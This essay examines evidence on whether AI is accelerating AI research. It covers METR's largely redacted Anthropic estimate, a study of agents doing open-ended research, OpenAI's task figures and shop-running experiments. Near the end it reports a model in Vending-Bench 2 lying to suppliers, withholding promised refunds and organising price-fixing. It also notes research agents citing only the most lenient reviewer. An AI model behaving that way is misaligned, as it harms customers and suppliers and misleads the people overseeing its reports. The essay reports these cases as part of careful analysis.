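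METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR is very unsure of this number. On the simplest reading, if progress rose from 1 unit a year to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 units a year without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

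Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's word. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

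Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and found no sustained doubling. It gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

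### Speed without judgement

A company can nearly double its research speed without letting AI make any of the important choices. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast but doesn't help with the other half, which is deciding what to try and what the results mean. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 hours, so she finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if AI did its half instantly, she could finish only twice as many.

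Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for using a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

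Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If AI takes two lines to do what a person did in one, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work.

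People at Anthropic still seem to make the most important choices themselves. They told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions by AI to the most important stages of training, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of its AI research Claude "led", and the estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude does much more when it leads a task than when it helps with a few lines of code, but a person still has to think of the high-level prompt. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are like the first 26%. If Claude first took over the tasks that were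 easiest to specify, the rest will be harder.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides better evidence that newer models help more. In this experiment, people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model was better at helping people improve AI training, which is part of what recursive self-improvement requires. But this was a pilot, and METR had chosen both the task and the measure of success.

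METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The research group Epoch AI also found strong evidence of faster progress in three of its four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. One of those measures is a set of mathematics benchmarks, and another is METR's time horizon, which uses mostly software tasks. Faster progress on these is weak evidence about work that nobody can score automatically.

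### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' choices as well as their engineering. It gave them the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so they could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

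One question was about the personas language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, including a one-day extension, and received $3,000 in model credits plus credits for specialised chips. It could search the web, start other agents to help and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

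The agents did all of the research engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

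The agents went wrong early. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap", because the agent had tested only a few possibilities. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas and abandoned them within ten hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect.

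Suppose a new method would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, and an agent tests it on 20 examples. About a quarter of the time, the method will get 10 or fewer right. An agent that tests six equally good methods this way, and drops any that fails to beat 50%, has about an 80% chance of discarding at least one.

Criticism did not help much. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious. But the agents gave those flaws no more weight than minor complaints. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its model credits unused. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

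The researchers also asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold using logs of failures in earlier trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems. Coding agents have improved their own scaffolds when a test showed which edits worked, but here Fable 5 had to work out for itself what had gone wrong.

### How much two rejections can show

An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both of these a quarter of the time. The repeated pattern in the logs is stronger evidence than the number of rejections. Two trial runs without extended reasoning had failed in the same ways. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, the new agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the whole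 $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data.

The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They were confident in their verdicts, but reviewers of AI research are not very consistent. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They add that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else.

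The study also didn't test a skilled researcher with the same six days and budget, so it can't rule out that a person would have failed too. It seems less likely that a good researcher would have dismissed six ideas on the first day and then left most of the money unspent while reviewers were still rejecting her paper.

METR's evidence covers a whole company and newer models, but most of it is secret, while Kirgis and colleagues provide detailed and largely open evidence on only two questions. The findings are compatible because people at Anthropic mostly chose the direction and AI sped up the work, whereas Kirgis's agents had to choose the direction themselves.

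### Trying many ideas instead of choosing good ones

Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI might greatly speed up AI research without being good at open-ended questions. An agent with poor judgement could make up for it by trying far more ideas. If one in five of a researcher's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's does, the agent has to test ten times as many ideas to find the same number that work.

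This works only if the test is good. Suppose it passes every idea that works, but also 5% of those that don't. A researcher who tests five ideas would expect one real success and 0.2 false ones. An agent that tests fifty would expect one real success and about 2.5 false ones, so most of what it reports will be wrong. The test is nearly perfect when the goal is to make a script run faster, but for a claim about how language models behave, someone has to decide what would count as evidence, and Kirgis's agents were bad at that.

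AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing test, and a reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could also be used to train better researchers. The AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, as the human graders did. This doesn't show that they can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same result.

### From benchmarks to ordinary research work

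METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

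OpenAI's figures for its own research work are more encouraging. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These are the company's own estimates, and it says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

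In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data of this kind from OpenAI and Google show that AI is much less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of less than about three hours, whereas in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because machines can mark only those. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasters had predicted.

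The kind of work seems to have affected success more than the length of the task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. The difference between shorter and longer tasks was smaller, with success rates of 46% and 35%. If the two groups typically took three and six hours, and agents had the same chance of failing in every hour, the success rate on the longer tasks would have been 0.46², or 21%.

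The agents did better at communication than at software, even though software is much easier to test automatically than a written summary. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. Perhaps people accept an adequate summary but not software that almost works. The software tasks may also have been harder for people in ways that the number of hours doesn't capture.

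### Shops run by language models

A shopkeeper makes many open-ended decisions, but the accounts eventually show whether they were profitable. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800.

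A beginner would probably have avoided many of the mistakes. The model did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Kirgis's agents later responded to criticism in much the same way, acknowledging it without changing what they did.

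By December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop was mostly profitable. It ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had better tools for tracking costs. People had also made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. Anthropic thought these procedures helped a great deal. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it usually approved requests for lenient treatment. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models' judgement and how much from the rules people had added to make up for the lack of it.

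The shop remained easy to manipulate. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom that month, journalists talked it into giving away nearly all of its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. The best average result rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Andon Labs instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it didn't pay and lied to suppliers. In a version with competitors, it organised price-fixing. The score was based only on the balance, so dishonesty could lower it only if a supplier or customer reacted.

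These models are several generations old, and newer ones may run shops much better. But the simulation shows why higher profits alone don't establish better judgement, since a good shopkeeper also knows which ways of making money are unacceptable, even if nobody has listed them.

### Telling a lag from a limit

Judgement may be improving but still lag behind skill at specified tasks. The rise in OpenAI's completion rates supports this reading, and so, more weakly, does the shop's return to profit. Alternatively, models may improve only at work that is checked, which fits the poor research decisions in Kirgis's study and the dishonesty in Vending-Bench. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful fits both readings, because we can't tell from one very low score whether a later model will do better.

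Repeating Kirgis's study with each new generation of models would help show whether skill at specified tasks becomes general judgement. If the share of acceptable papers rose from 10% to 40%, researchers would need about 32 unpublished papers per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At $3,000 per paper, the model credits would cost less than $100,000 per generation, but finding enough willing authors would be difficult. The graders should not know which papers came from machines, and some of the papers should come from people who had the same six days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models on a larger set of papers.

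Researchers could also score how well agents choose research directions. They could give agents and experienced scientists the same 200 research proposals and ask which would work. They would then have to carry out a random sample of the proposals, because if they ran only the ones the scientists liked, they would have no outcomes for the rest.

Even clear improvement on such tests could have two explanations. Skill at specified tasks may carry over to judgement, though with a delay, or developers may have trained the models on experts' grades, which would make judging research papers another task with a check. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what each model had trained on. If training on mathematics and code alone also made models better at choosing research questions, that would be strong evidence that the skill carries over. If models improved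 at this only after training on experts' choices, and only in the fields those experts had covered, the gains would still be limited to tasks with a check.
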